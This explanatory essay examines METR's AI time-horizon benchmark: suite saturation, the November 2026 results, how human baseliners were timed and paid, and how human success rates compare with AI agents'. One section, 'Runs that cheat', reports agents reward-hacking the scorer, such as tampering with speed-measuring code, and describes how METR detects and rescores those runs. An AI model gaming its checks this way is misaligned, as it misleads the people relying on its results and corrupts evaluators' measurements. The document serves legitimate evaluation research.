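This happens because METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the 50% point to locate it, and when a model passes most of the suite, few tasks are longer. If a random redraw of the tasks leaves out several long ones that the model fails, the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, where METR has no data and must extrapolate. A redraw that shifts the estimate down has a smaller effect, because the suite has plenty of shorter tasks to constrain the curve.

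Cotra accordingly advises against taking the 12 hours literally. The suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and METR more often had to guess how long the long tasks would take humans. She calls the benchmark nearly saturated and finds it very hard to tell levels of capability apart in this range. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still within the interval around that estimate. The ranking is more secure than this overlap suggests, because both models were tested on the same tasks and share much of the error. It is much less clear whether Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead or several times ahead.

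The first suite had little room left to measure better models. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, one reader gave the overall scores as 66% for o3 and 75% for Opus 4.5. Those nine points corresponded to roughly a tripling of the horizon. At the same rate, the remaining 25 points would allow four to five more doublings, even if every remaining task were sound and a model could reach 100%. With a doubling every four months, models would have reached the top score in about a year and a half, and the upper part of the suite would have stopped giving usable measurements well before then.

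The larger suite postponed the problem by only a few months. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Above that point, the chart cannot reliably show whether a model is far better than its predecessor or only slightly better. The chart also has gaps because METR needs at least a week or two to run the suite, as the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repair. Several notable models of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had no published horizon for a time, so the highest point on the chart did not always represent the most capable public model.

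### Runs that cheat

Strong agents sometimes cheat the automatic scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent that has to make a program faster might tamper with the code that measures its speed. According to Metavert, clean comparisons became harder later in 2026 because of reward hacking and because the strongest models had exceeded the benchmark's range.

To find such runs, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious transcripts, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then review each flagged run and decide whether to change its score before METR fits the curve. A run that passed the automatic check can therefore still count as a failure.

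Counting a cheated run as a failure does not show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task six times. It completes the task properly twice, cheats three times and fails once. Its success rate would be 83% if METR accepted every pass, 33% if METR counted the cheats as failures, and 67% if METR dropped those runs. Without cheating, the agent might have solved the task in all three of those runs or in none. For a task of middling length, dozens of other tasks dilute the effect of this choice. But only a few long tasks determine the curve near the top of the suite, so the treatment of a handful of runs there can move the horizon by hours.

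The right way to count cheated runs depends on the question. For someone deciding whether to hand a job to a model, a cheated run is a failure because the job did not get done. A forecaster who wants to know what the model can do has more reason to worry that counting cheated runs as failures understates its ability, since better training or a firmer instruction might lead it to complete some of those tasks honestly. Comparisons between models also suffer if one cheats more than another, because the gap between their horizons then partly reflects the difference in cheating.

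### The November 2026 update

METR published results on a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others are more open-ended and call for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by ten every year, compared with 3.4 for the original paper's seven-month doubling time.

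Some coverage confuses these rates. Newsroom America and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) both give four months as the original chart's finding. That figure is close to the later estimates, so a reader who takes it for the original rate will miss most of the acceleration.

Faisal also relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. This is compatible with a 27-hour horizon, because a model can sometimes finish tasks longer than its horizon. With the slope from the earlier worked example, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks.

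The new figure should not be treated as a continuation of the old ones. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Growth from 12 to 27 hours in nine and a half months is one doubling every eight months, slower than the trend METR reported in 2025. If the 12-hour estimate was right and horizons had doubled every 3.6 months, the best model in November would have reached about 75 hours. Part of the discrepancy may come from error in the 12-hour estimate, which had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Another part is probably that the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones with the same human time, so Opus 4.6 would have had a shorter horizon on them. If so, a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks reflects more ability than a 27-hour horizon on the old ones, and the hour is not a fixed unit of AI capability even within METR's own software tests.

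In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she judged that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original median. But if the new tasks are harder at a given length, she may have been right in March that models were improving faster than she had predicted. The match with her January median may then be partly a coincidence, because harder tasks would lower the measured horizon.

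Faisal reports that most human times in the new collection are estimates, so the new figures depend heavily on METR's judgment of how long the work would take. If the true times of the longest tasks were a third shorter than METR's estimates, 27 hours would become 18. If the overestimate grew with task length, progress would look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler's robustness check gives some reassurance about the older trend, but not about the new collection.

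Kinniment and colleagues also compared models more directly with skilled humans on the same METR coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat them. For these tasks, the comparison is easier to interpret than a horizon because it doesn't require converting difficulty into hours or extrapolating past the longest task. However, it doesn't put tasks of different lengths on a common scale, and it covers clearly scored work, the kind current models do best.

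## Timing studies: whose working time sets the length of a task

The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, but that time depends on who does them. An engineer who maintains a program can often fix it in minutes, while a capable person unfamiliar with it needs more than an hour. In METR's own small comparison, the gap was more than tenfold in most cases, which is about as much as horizons grow in a year at the recent rate.

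### How METR timed people

For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used just over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Nathan Witkin's critique of METR's chart, published in Transformer, takes its recruitment details from METR's separate paper on HCAST, the largest of its task collections. METR found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for quick and successful work.

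The contractors worked on the same software platform as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices so that staff could check for cheating. They were not allowed to use AI tools on HCAST, and METR threw out attempts that broke this rule. According to Nguyen and Fithian, each task in the second suite typically got about four attempts. METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

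METR timed the very short tasks in a purpose-built web app because its usual set-up adds anything from a few seconds to tens of seconds, which is longer than a two-second question takes to answer. METR's own employees answered the questions, and the clock started after the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer. People working on the research problems of RE-Bench had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR did not measure completion times for those problems.

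A minute of measured time therefore includes somewhat different activities in different parts of the suite. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port, even though METR had designed the tasks to need little background.

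### Strangers and maintainers

METR uses "context" to mean what experienced employees know about a project that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. For example, a maintainer may recognise a bug because a similar one appeared last year, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

METR tested how much it matters whose time is measured, using five issues from one of its own code repositories and splitting one into two tasks. Maintainers had already fixed the issues as part of their jobs. METR then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors, and maintainers scored the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the code could be merged without changes and 0.25 meant it needed small changes first. Four of the tasks have times for both groups.

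| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-folder error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of a two-part issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments across ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the ratios of contractor time to maintainer time as 5 to 18. If these ratios held for longer work, a job that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour, and the maintainer would find a "five-hour" AI system far less impressive.

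But four pairs of times are too few to show that the ratio holds for longer work, and they fit another pattern about as well. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. If contractors take about 80 minutes to learn their way around unfamiliar code and then work at a maintainer's pace, the contractor's five hours would correspond to 3 hours 40 minutes for the maintainer. One issue that took a maintainer almost four hours could have helped decide between the two patterns, but there is no contractor time for it.

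METR's check of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source projects, supports the view that lack of context adds a fixed amount of time to a task. Annotators had sorted the bugs by how long they would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR gave its contractors four bugs from the "under 15 minutes" group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two bugs from the "one to four hours" group took contractors between two and three hours, well within the predicted range. Lack of context slowed the contractors a great deal on small repairs but not detectably on larger ones, though six bugs is a small sample.

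Kwa and colleagues ran three models on the repository issues and found that the results were roughly in line with contractor time and worse than maintainer time would suggest. For o1, whose horizon was then 39 minutes, the slope from the earlier worked example implies an average success rate on the four tasks in the table of about 80% using the maintainers' times and about 33% using the contractors' times. The model's average mark was 0.43, closer to the contractor-based figure, although a mark for quality is not quite the same as a success rate.

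The averages hide large differences between tasks. o1 scored 0.88 on the missing-folder error and 0.85 on the half-issue, but zero on the comments, which none of the three models managed in about 30 runs. Yet maintainers took equally long on all three tasks, and contractors' times were nearly equal too. Contractors also often did not know the tools and had to ask what a particular program was for, whereas the models knew the tools but got lost in the larger codebase. The time low-context humans take can therefore match the models' overall level of success without measuring what makes the models fail.

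Most of METR's two-hour tasks are self-contained, so nobody maintains them the way METR's engineers maintain their own repository. The gap therefore doesn't mean that these tasks really take 20 minutes. It matters when someone applies a horizon to ordinary work, where the person the AI might replace usually knows the project well.

### Skill, pay and Witkin's objection

On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues think their contractors were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the recorded lengths too short for an average employee. METR adds in its January note that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still. Good engineers can also be slow outside their speciality, and the HCAST team acknowledged that it sometimes gave people tasks that only loosely matched their expertise. Nobody has measured the net effect.

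Witkin goes further, arguing that about three successful timings per task, from people recruited through one organisation's contacts, cannot represent software engineers in general, let alone humans in general. He also objects to paying participants by the hour in a study that measures how long they take. Separately from METR's timing methods, he complains that the tasks themselves are unrealistic.

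The bonus rules he reports illustrate his point about pay. A contractor who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time everyone spent on the task. The fastest successful contractor also got the full hourly rate times that average. On a task that averages two hours, finishing half an hour sooner forgoes half an hour's wages, and the speed bonus is worth two hours' wages. Hurrying therefore raises expected pay only if it raises the chance of being fastest by more than 25 percentage points. Many contractors would earn more by not hurrying.

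That calculation assumes that the contractor has nothing else to do. If another METR task is waiting, the contractor can earn the same wage by spending the saved half-hour on it. Kwa and colleagues worried about the opposite, that their payments encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Hourly pay may have lengthened some successful attempts, but Witkin has no comparison group to show by how much. A reader of his article suggested using the claim to predict how a differently paid sample would perform, which would be fairly simple to test.

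METR did not comment to Transformer before publication. However, on its page of current horizons, it advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that somebody with little or no context, "like a new hire or freelance contractor", could complete in two hours. It accepts that its figures probably overstate how long experts would take, because professionals normally know much more about their work. METR considers the comparison with AI agents fair because the agents start with equally little context.

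Witkin and METR agree that a maintainer, who has more context, would be faster than the people METR timed, but they disagree about whether this makes the measured times wrong. METR's answer is reasonable as a definition, and it resolves this complaint provided that people who quote the number also say what kind of worker it describes. It does not resolve the complaint about sampling, because well-qualified acquaintances of METR's staff may not be typical of new hires or freelancers either.

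### People who gave up

In the first suite, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful timings out of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks they used. Leaving out the rest makes tasks look shorter. In the earlier example, one person needs 20 minutes and another 80, so the task's length is 40 minutes. If a third person gives up after two hours, METR's method still gives 40 minutes, even though she would have needed more than two hours, if she could have finished at all. Counting her time as just two hours would raise the geometric mean to 58 minutes.

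*Survival analysis* is the standard way to use such incomplete observations. Medical researchers developed much of it for trials that end while some patients are still alive, which gives only a minimum survival time for those patients. It would treat an abandoned two-hour attempt in METR's data as evidence that the task takes more than two hours.

METR did not do this, partly because it would have needed many more attempts to learn how people's chances of success grow with time. Many people also seemed to fail because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and such failures are little evidence of how hard the task is for an AI model. For example, we can't conclude much about a database task if someone who has never used a database abandons it after ten minutes.

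Other failures do reflect difficulty, and they are concentrated among the long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. A cut-off adds to these failures. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR mostly stopped people at about eight hours and let them drop tasks on which they were making no progress. Suppose four engineers would need 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours for a task. The geometric mean of all four times is 7.9 hours, but only the first two engineers would finish before the cut-off, so METR would record their mean of 4.9 hours. If the task were a tenth as long, all four would finish and METR would record the right figure. Kwa and colleagues are therefore less confident in the lengths of their longest tasks. They expect these lengths to be too short and think they may be underestimating the pace of progress as a result.

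In his re-analysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A five-hour horizon would become 6 hours 24 minutes to 7 hours 21 minutes. METR's choice therefore makes AI systems look weaker than they would if failed attempts were taken into account, contrary to Witkin's suspicion that every shortcut in the timing makes them look stronger. If many of the failures had nothing to do with the task, the right correction is presumably somewhat smaller.

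### Tasks without a timing

Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks in the first suite, about one in eight. They based these estimates on how long similar tasks had taken and how long colleagues took when testing whether a task worked, although those tests didn't follow the rules for proper timings. In the second suite, 29% of the task lengths were estimates. Faisal reported that most of the human times in the November 2026 collection are estimates.

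The reason is largely cost. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of skilled work, or $8,000 to $16,000 at METR's hourly rates before any bonus. If half of the attempts fail, four usable timings cost twice as much. Timing sixteen such tasks, with four attempts at each, would take as many hours as all the timings behind the 2025 paper. Engineers who can set aside a full working week for somebody else's test are also hard to find, and they may differ from those who can't.

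Estimates are therefore most common among the tasks now used to measure the best models. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in METR's suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Whether that makes it a 10-hour or a 20-hour system depends heavily on how long those 19 tasks would take a person.

The SWE-bench comparison gives some idea of how far off estimates can be. METR converted the annotators' groups into numbers by taking the geometric mean of each group's limits, which gave 3.9 minutes for bugs in the shortest group. Its contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried, more than eight times as long. For the group of one to four hours, the estimate was 120 minutes and the contractors averaged 132. Part of the error on the short bugs comes from the crude conversion, and part from the annotators'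 assumption that the engineer already knew the code. Every estimate is for a particular kind of worker, and if that worker differs from the people METR timed, the suite's estimated and measured times are in different units.

Researchers estimating a 40-hour task today have a harder job than those annotators did, because they have few timed tasks of similar length to compare it with. People also often underestimate how long large software projects will take. But someone who has just built a task and knows all its traps may overestimate how long an engineer new to it would need, and without timings researchers can't tell which error is larger.

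### Whether the timed person may use AI

METR's contractors could use AI on RE-Bench but not on HCAST. RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so help from AI does not shorten them but raises the average human score, and therefore the score an AI agent needs to pass. Kwa and colleagues note that the human scores may be too high for this reason. This makes the agents look slightly worse.

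Letting people use AI while they are timed would shorten tasks that are timed in the ordinary way. If an assistant halved everyone's working time, every task length and every horizon would also halve, even though the AI agents performed exactly as before. This distortion grows as assistants improve. Once a model can do a four-hour job alone, a person with access to it may need only ten minutes to write the request and check the answer. The job would then count as a ten-minute task, and the model's own success would have lowered its horizon. Timing people who work without AI avoids this circularity and keeps task lengths comparable from year to year.

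The drawback of timing people without AI is that fewer and fewer workplaces operate that way. An employer deciding whether to leave a job entirely to an AI system would normally compare the system with an employee who also uses AI. METR's horizons don't give that comparison, and dividing them all by an average speed-up would be wrong, because assistants help much more with some tasks than with others.

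### Why the trend survives errors that the horizon does not

Most of these choices change the horizon of a particular model, and some by a great deal. Whether they change the doubling time depends on whether the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Let T be the time that one fixed kind of worker would need, and suppose that METR records

recorded time = c × Tᵏ

The factor c represents an error of the same proportion on every task, which shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The exponent k represents an error whose proportion changes steadily with task length. It changes the line's slope because the chart shows k times the true number of doublings, so the true doubling time is k times the measured one.

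Stronger baseliners on harder tasks would produce a k below 1. Suppose METR gives one-minute tasks to ordinary engineers and 16-hour tasks to engineers who are twice as fast, with a smooth progression in between. The tasks span 9.9 doublings, but the recorded times span only 8.9 because the strong engineers finish the 16-hour tasks in eight hours. So k is 0.9, and a measured doubling time of seven months would correspond to a true one of 6.3 months. This possibility is worth taking seriously because matching people to tasks in this way is sensible if the aim is to get any successful timings at all.

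Time horizons rose much faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's own suite. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1, the horizon on METR's tasks rose from 8.6 to 39 minutes, a factor of less than five. On SWE-bench Verified it rose from 1.2 to 51 minutes, a factor of 43. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the steeper trend to annotators underestimating how long easy bugs take to fix, which lowered the horizons of weak models and barely affected those of strong ones.

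Before the November re-analysis, METR's published intervals and most outside work did not account for errors in the human times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an earlier statistical critique, treated the human times as known because its author lacked the raw data, and warned that this made its intervals too narrow. Witkin expected intervals for the human times to be enormous.

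ErnestScribbler included three neglected sources of uncertainty in the calculation: the small number of timings per task, the failed attempts, and the guesses for tasks that no one completed. This widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. If width is counted in doublings, an interval that ran from half to double the estimate would now run from about 0.45 to 2.2 times the estimate. Random errors have little effect because there are many tasks. A slow contractor makes a few tasks look too long and a fast one makes others look too short, which hardly changes a curve fitted to all of them. METR had found much the same when it multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread.

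The errors do not cancel out if everyone METR recruited was faster, or slower, than is typical for the profession. If that shared error is as large as the spread between people, it could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere between 2 hours 10 minutes and 11 hours 30 minutes. Witkin's objection to the sample is strong here, because adding more contractors from the same network would not reduce the error. The objection matters much more for the horizon of any one model than for the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% throughout the re-analysis.

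The bias from stronger baseliners remains untested. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data showing who attempted which tasks. Witkin suspects the opposite bias. He thinks specialists would save little time on short tasks and much more on long ones, which would mean that METR overstates the length of its long tasks and that AI progress is slower than the chart suggests. The SWE-bench timings do not support him, since outsiders lost most of their time on the short bugs. But those timings concern knowledge of a codebase, and he may still be right about expertise in a field such as cryptography.

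METR argued in its January note that errors in task length have little effect on its estimate of the doubling time. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the longest tasks relative to the shortest would change the doubling time by only about 8%. This argument is weaker for trends over a single year. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

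If METR had overestimated the length of tasks over eight hours by 50%, and correcting the error lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in proportion, the horizon would fall from 12 hours to 8. The model's lead over Opus 4.5 would shrink from 1.3 doublings to 0.7, so nearly half of the apparent progress between the two models would have come from the overestimates.

Long-range forecasts depend much more on how fast the horizon grows than on its current length. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, and project a horizon of one working month 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if the true horizons were all half as long, but another 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

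### Choosing the worker to suit the question

A forecaster tracking progress over several years can use almost any kind of worker as the reference, as long as they use the same kind for short and long tasks and for old and new task suites. METR's contractors work fairly well for tasks of up to about eight hours. For longer tasks, a few dozen proper timings would help more than many additional tasks with estimated lengths.

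METR's low-context contractor is the natural comparison for a company that would otherwise send a self-contained job to a freelancer. The company can use METR's hours without converting them, but it still has to check whether its job resembles METR's tasks.

For a team that maintains its own software, the relevant comparison is between the AI system and the maintainer, including the time spent checking. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to mark a solution to one of their issues. If a repair takes a maintainer five minutes by hand and an AI system succeeds half the time, the maintainer would spend 3.5 minutes checking the system's work and an average of 2.5 minutes fixing what it got wrong. The total is six minutes, one more than doing the repair by hand, not counting the time to write the request. On a repair that takes the maintainer two hours, the same success rate could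 save most of an hour.

Estimating how much AI could speed up research at a leading laboratory requires the working times of that laboratory's engineers, who know the code and are faster than most contractors. Horizons based on their times would be shorter than METR's. Economists interested in employment can't use METR's timings either, because they need those of ordinary staff on their usual salaries, using whatever AI tools their employer provides.

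## Human success rates: do people have a time horizon

METR bases its task lengths on successful human attempts, but placing people on the same scale as AI systems also requires counting failed ones. When METR fitted its usual success curve to its human baseliners, they had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3, which METR originally put at 110 minutes, passed that in April 2025, and ten months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about eight times the human figure. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low, so these numbers don't establish that AI has overtaken skilled engineers.

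### How often the baseliners succeeded

METR's staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at the very short tasks. For longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts (51%) when they include RE-Bench, and 286 in about 460 (62%) for the HCAST tasks alone.

They show success by task length only as a chart, but a forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, analyses the curve behind it. In the notation used earlier, a version of the post titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives a = 2.55 and b = 0.39 for the baseliners, and a = 4.1 and b = 0.58 for GPT-5. The table shows values from both curves, calculated with slopes that reproduce the post's 50% horizons of 98 minutes for the baseliners and 137 minutes for GPT-5.

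| Human time of the task | Baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 3% |

GPT-5 is more reliable than people on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, and people are more reliable on longer ones. The bottom rows of the table are based on very little data. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), half of the 96 tasks with human timings in METR's second suite take 24 minutes or less, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. The row for a working month is an extrapolation to nine times the length of that longest task.

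### Why human success falls more slowly

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) notes the flatter human curve. If people ran the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, a 50% success rate at an hour and a half would mean 25% at three hours and about 0.4% at twelve. On METR's chart, people were still above 20% at twelve hours.

Gus Hamilton measured the difference in 2026 by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard formula from survival analysis. The curve's shape parameter is 1 when the risk of failure is constant, and a lower value means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports Hamilton's estimates as about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

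Equal horizons would not mean equal ability. Suppose a person and an AI system both have a 50% horizon of two hours. On a 16-hour task, a person with a shape of 0.37 has a 22% chance of success. The AI system has a 9% chance if its shape is 0.6, and 1% if it is 0.9. On a 15-minute task, the person has a 73% chance and an AI system with a shape of 0.6 has an 82% chance. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, also concludes that at equal horizons, people would do better than AI systems on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

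Ord suggests two reasons why the human curve may be flatter: people may be better at catching their own mistakes, or the curve may be flatter because METR pooled people of different ability. If everyone has a constant risk of failure, but half the baseliners have a horizon of 27 minutes and the other half one of ten hours, together they succeed 50% of the time at an hour and a half and 22% of the time at twelve hours, much as METR's baseliners did. At twelve hours nearly all the successes come from the stronger half. Each AI system has its own curve, so differences in ability between systems cannot flatten it. Differences between tasks can flatten any of the curves, and Zhao shows that a success curve alone cannot separate that effect from a risk that really falls as the work goes on, so the 0.37 does not prove that people's risk of failure falls as they work.

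METR's way of collecting the data may have flattened the human curve too. Someone who lacks the right expertise can fail a ten-minute task as easily as a long one, which lowers the success rate on short tasks. For long tasks, the rate is kept up by the rule that a task has a measured length only if somebody finished it. With four attempts per task, that means a timed task can't have a success rate below 25%. A task that nobody finishes is either dropped or given an estimated length. If the fit relies on timed tasks, part of the slow decline comes from this rule.

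### Measuring people against their own times

There is a deeper problem with the human horizon, because the same attempts supply both the success rates and the task lengths.

Kwa and colleagues observe that, on one natural reading, a person given x hours should have a horizon of x hours. If a task's length is the time by which half of a group would finish it, then half of a group given eight hours will finish an eight-hour task, and fewer will finish anything longer. The group's horizon is therefore eight hours, the time it was given. A group that works half as fast would also have an eight-hour horizon if given eight hours, because each task would be twice as long when measured by that group's own times. So a horizon based on a group's own times does not measure the group's ability.

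A human time horizon becomes informative when one group works on tasks that another group has timed. If engineers were twice as fast as METR's contractors and had eight hours per task, they would have a 16-hour horizon on the contractors' scale. An AI system's horizon is similar, because the system's own speed doesn't affect the task lengths.

METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours. It was only about an hour and a half, for several reasons. One is that METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler's correction for this raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. Raising the human horizon by as much would bring it to between 2 hours 5 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes, still far from eight hours. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from people who were given tasks outside their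 specialty, or who gave up because they expected to earn more on another task.

How much giving up matters is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose twenty people attempt a task at each of three lengths.

| Length | Finished | Worked on but failed | Gave up | Success if giving up is failure | Success without those who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14 | 2 | 4 | 70% | 88% |
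| 1 hour | 10 | 3 | 7 | 50% | 77% |
| 10 hours | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20% | 50% |

These people have a 50% horizon of one hour if giving up counts as failure, and ten hours if those who gave up are left out. The ten-hour figure assumes that those who gave up would have done as well as those who carried on, so it is too long if people mostly left because they were stuck. The one-hour figure is too short if many left for better-paid work. If everyone had persisted, between 20% and 80% might have finished the ten-hour task, and the records are not enough to narrow that range.

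METR counts giving up as failure for both humans and AI agents. In the sample of failed runs by OpenAI's o1, half ended because the agent abandoned the task too early. But a contractor who left a task could earn money on the next one, whereas the agent gained nothing by stopping. Paying people only for finished work, with no other task to move to, would make the human and AI results more comparable.

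### Where the two curves cross

The author of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* accepts that the human data are weak but would still use them. In the author's view, a fixed 50% standard has no known connection to what people achieve. Nobody has shown that engineers would complete half of all month-long tasks if those tasks kept getting harder in the way METR's do. Many people assume they would, because they picture a month of fairly routine programming, but the task could equally be a difficult theorem. The post therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the length up to which an AI system is more reliable than people:

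crossing point = 2^((a_AI − a_human)/(b_AI − b_human))

For GPT-5 this measure gives 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours, which is the point at which the order of the columns in the first table reverses. Horizons on this measure doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The model's slope was 0.40, almost the same as the human one, and when two lines are nearly parallel, a tiny error in either slope moves their crossing point enormously. The author reads the number as a sign that the model had caught up with METR's baseliners over the task lengths METR tests, not as a literal horizon.

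Even that depends on how the people who gave up would have done with proper motivation. When the author reran the calculation on the assumption that properly motivated engineers would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 outperformed people only on tasks of up to 35.9 minutes, rather than at every practical length. The assumption is not extreme. In the invented example above, the success rate on the longest task would rise from 20% to 50% if six of the twelve people who gave up had finished.

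The author finds that the date when AI overtakes people at all task lengths is less sensitive, moving from September to late December 2026 under the stronger assumption. But this projection uses a curve that shoots up to infinity, and the author warns that the statistical case for that curve depends on which models are included.

### Can an individual have a horizon at all?

One view is that people have no fixed horizon, because they learn while they work, ask colleagues for help and stay with some projects for years. Kwa and colleagues note that a new employee may take weeks to become productive, so the same person would succeed at different tasks in the first week and the sixth month. They also say that an artificial general intelligence that can do everything human experts can, at the required success rate, would have an infinite horizon. This fits the intuition that people can finish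 work of any length if they have enough time and help.

A reader of the post asked what a 50% chance of completing a year-long task would mean for a hired person, and whether the half who fail would be unable to do it even in ten years. For some tasks they would, and for others they would just need more time. METR's human success rate doesn't separate these cases, because a contractor who runs out of time and one who could never have solved the problem both count as failures.

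The opposing position is that an individual working alone on a fixed budget does have a horizon, and that AI can be fairly compared only with such a person. Ngo's "t-AGI", which has to beat most experts who have time t for a task, is close to this. Ruling out help matters because a person who finishes a three-year project with a manager, colleagues and specialist advice shows what an organisation can do, and a comparable AI system would also need access to people or other agents.

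This second position gives the better test, though a time budget alone doesn't produce a useful human horizon. If people are measured against their own completion times, their horizon is just the budget they were given. The budget does allow a direct comparison between people and AI systems on the same work. That needn't be the only fair comparison, since an employer who would normally assign a team learns little from knowing that an AI system outperforms one engineer working alone.

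### The same hours for both

METR had already run such a contest in 2024 using the research problems in RE-Bench. Wijk and colleagues gave people and AI agents equal time and compared their scores. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved quickly at first, but people made better use of additional time. These agents are long out of date, but the result shows why a claim that AI is "better than a human" is incomplete unless it states how many hours each was given.

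Newer models soon narrowed the gap between AI agents and people at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues report that 4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs reached the average score of people who had worked for about eight hours, compared with 40% for o3, released two months later. If human scores are spread evenly around their average, a typical participant reaches it about half the time, so o3 was already close to an ordinary expert on these problems.

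How models compare with people depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests of November 2026, models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Comparing models directly with people shows such differences, which a single overall time horizon would average out.

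The latest study with a fixed time budget, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured how much a newer AI helper speeds people up. In this pilot, published on 30 November, people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as a helper. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an AI helper, so the pilot cannot show whether Fable 5 beats an unaided person. Adding a group of people without AI and a group of agents without people would let researchers compare all three on the same task.

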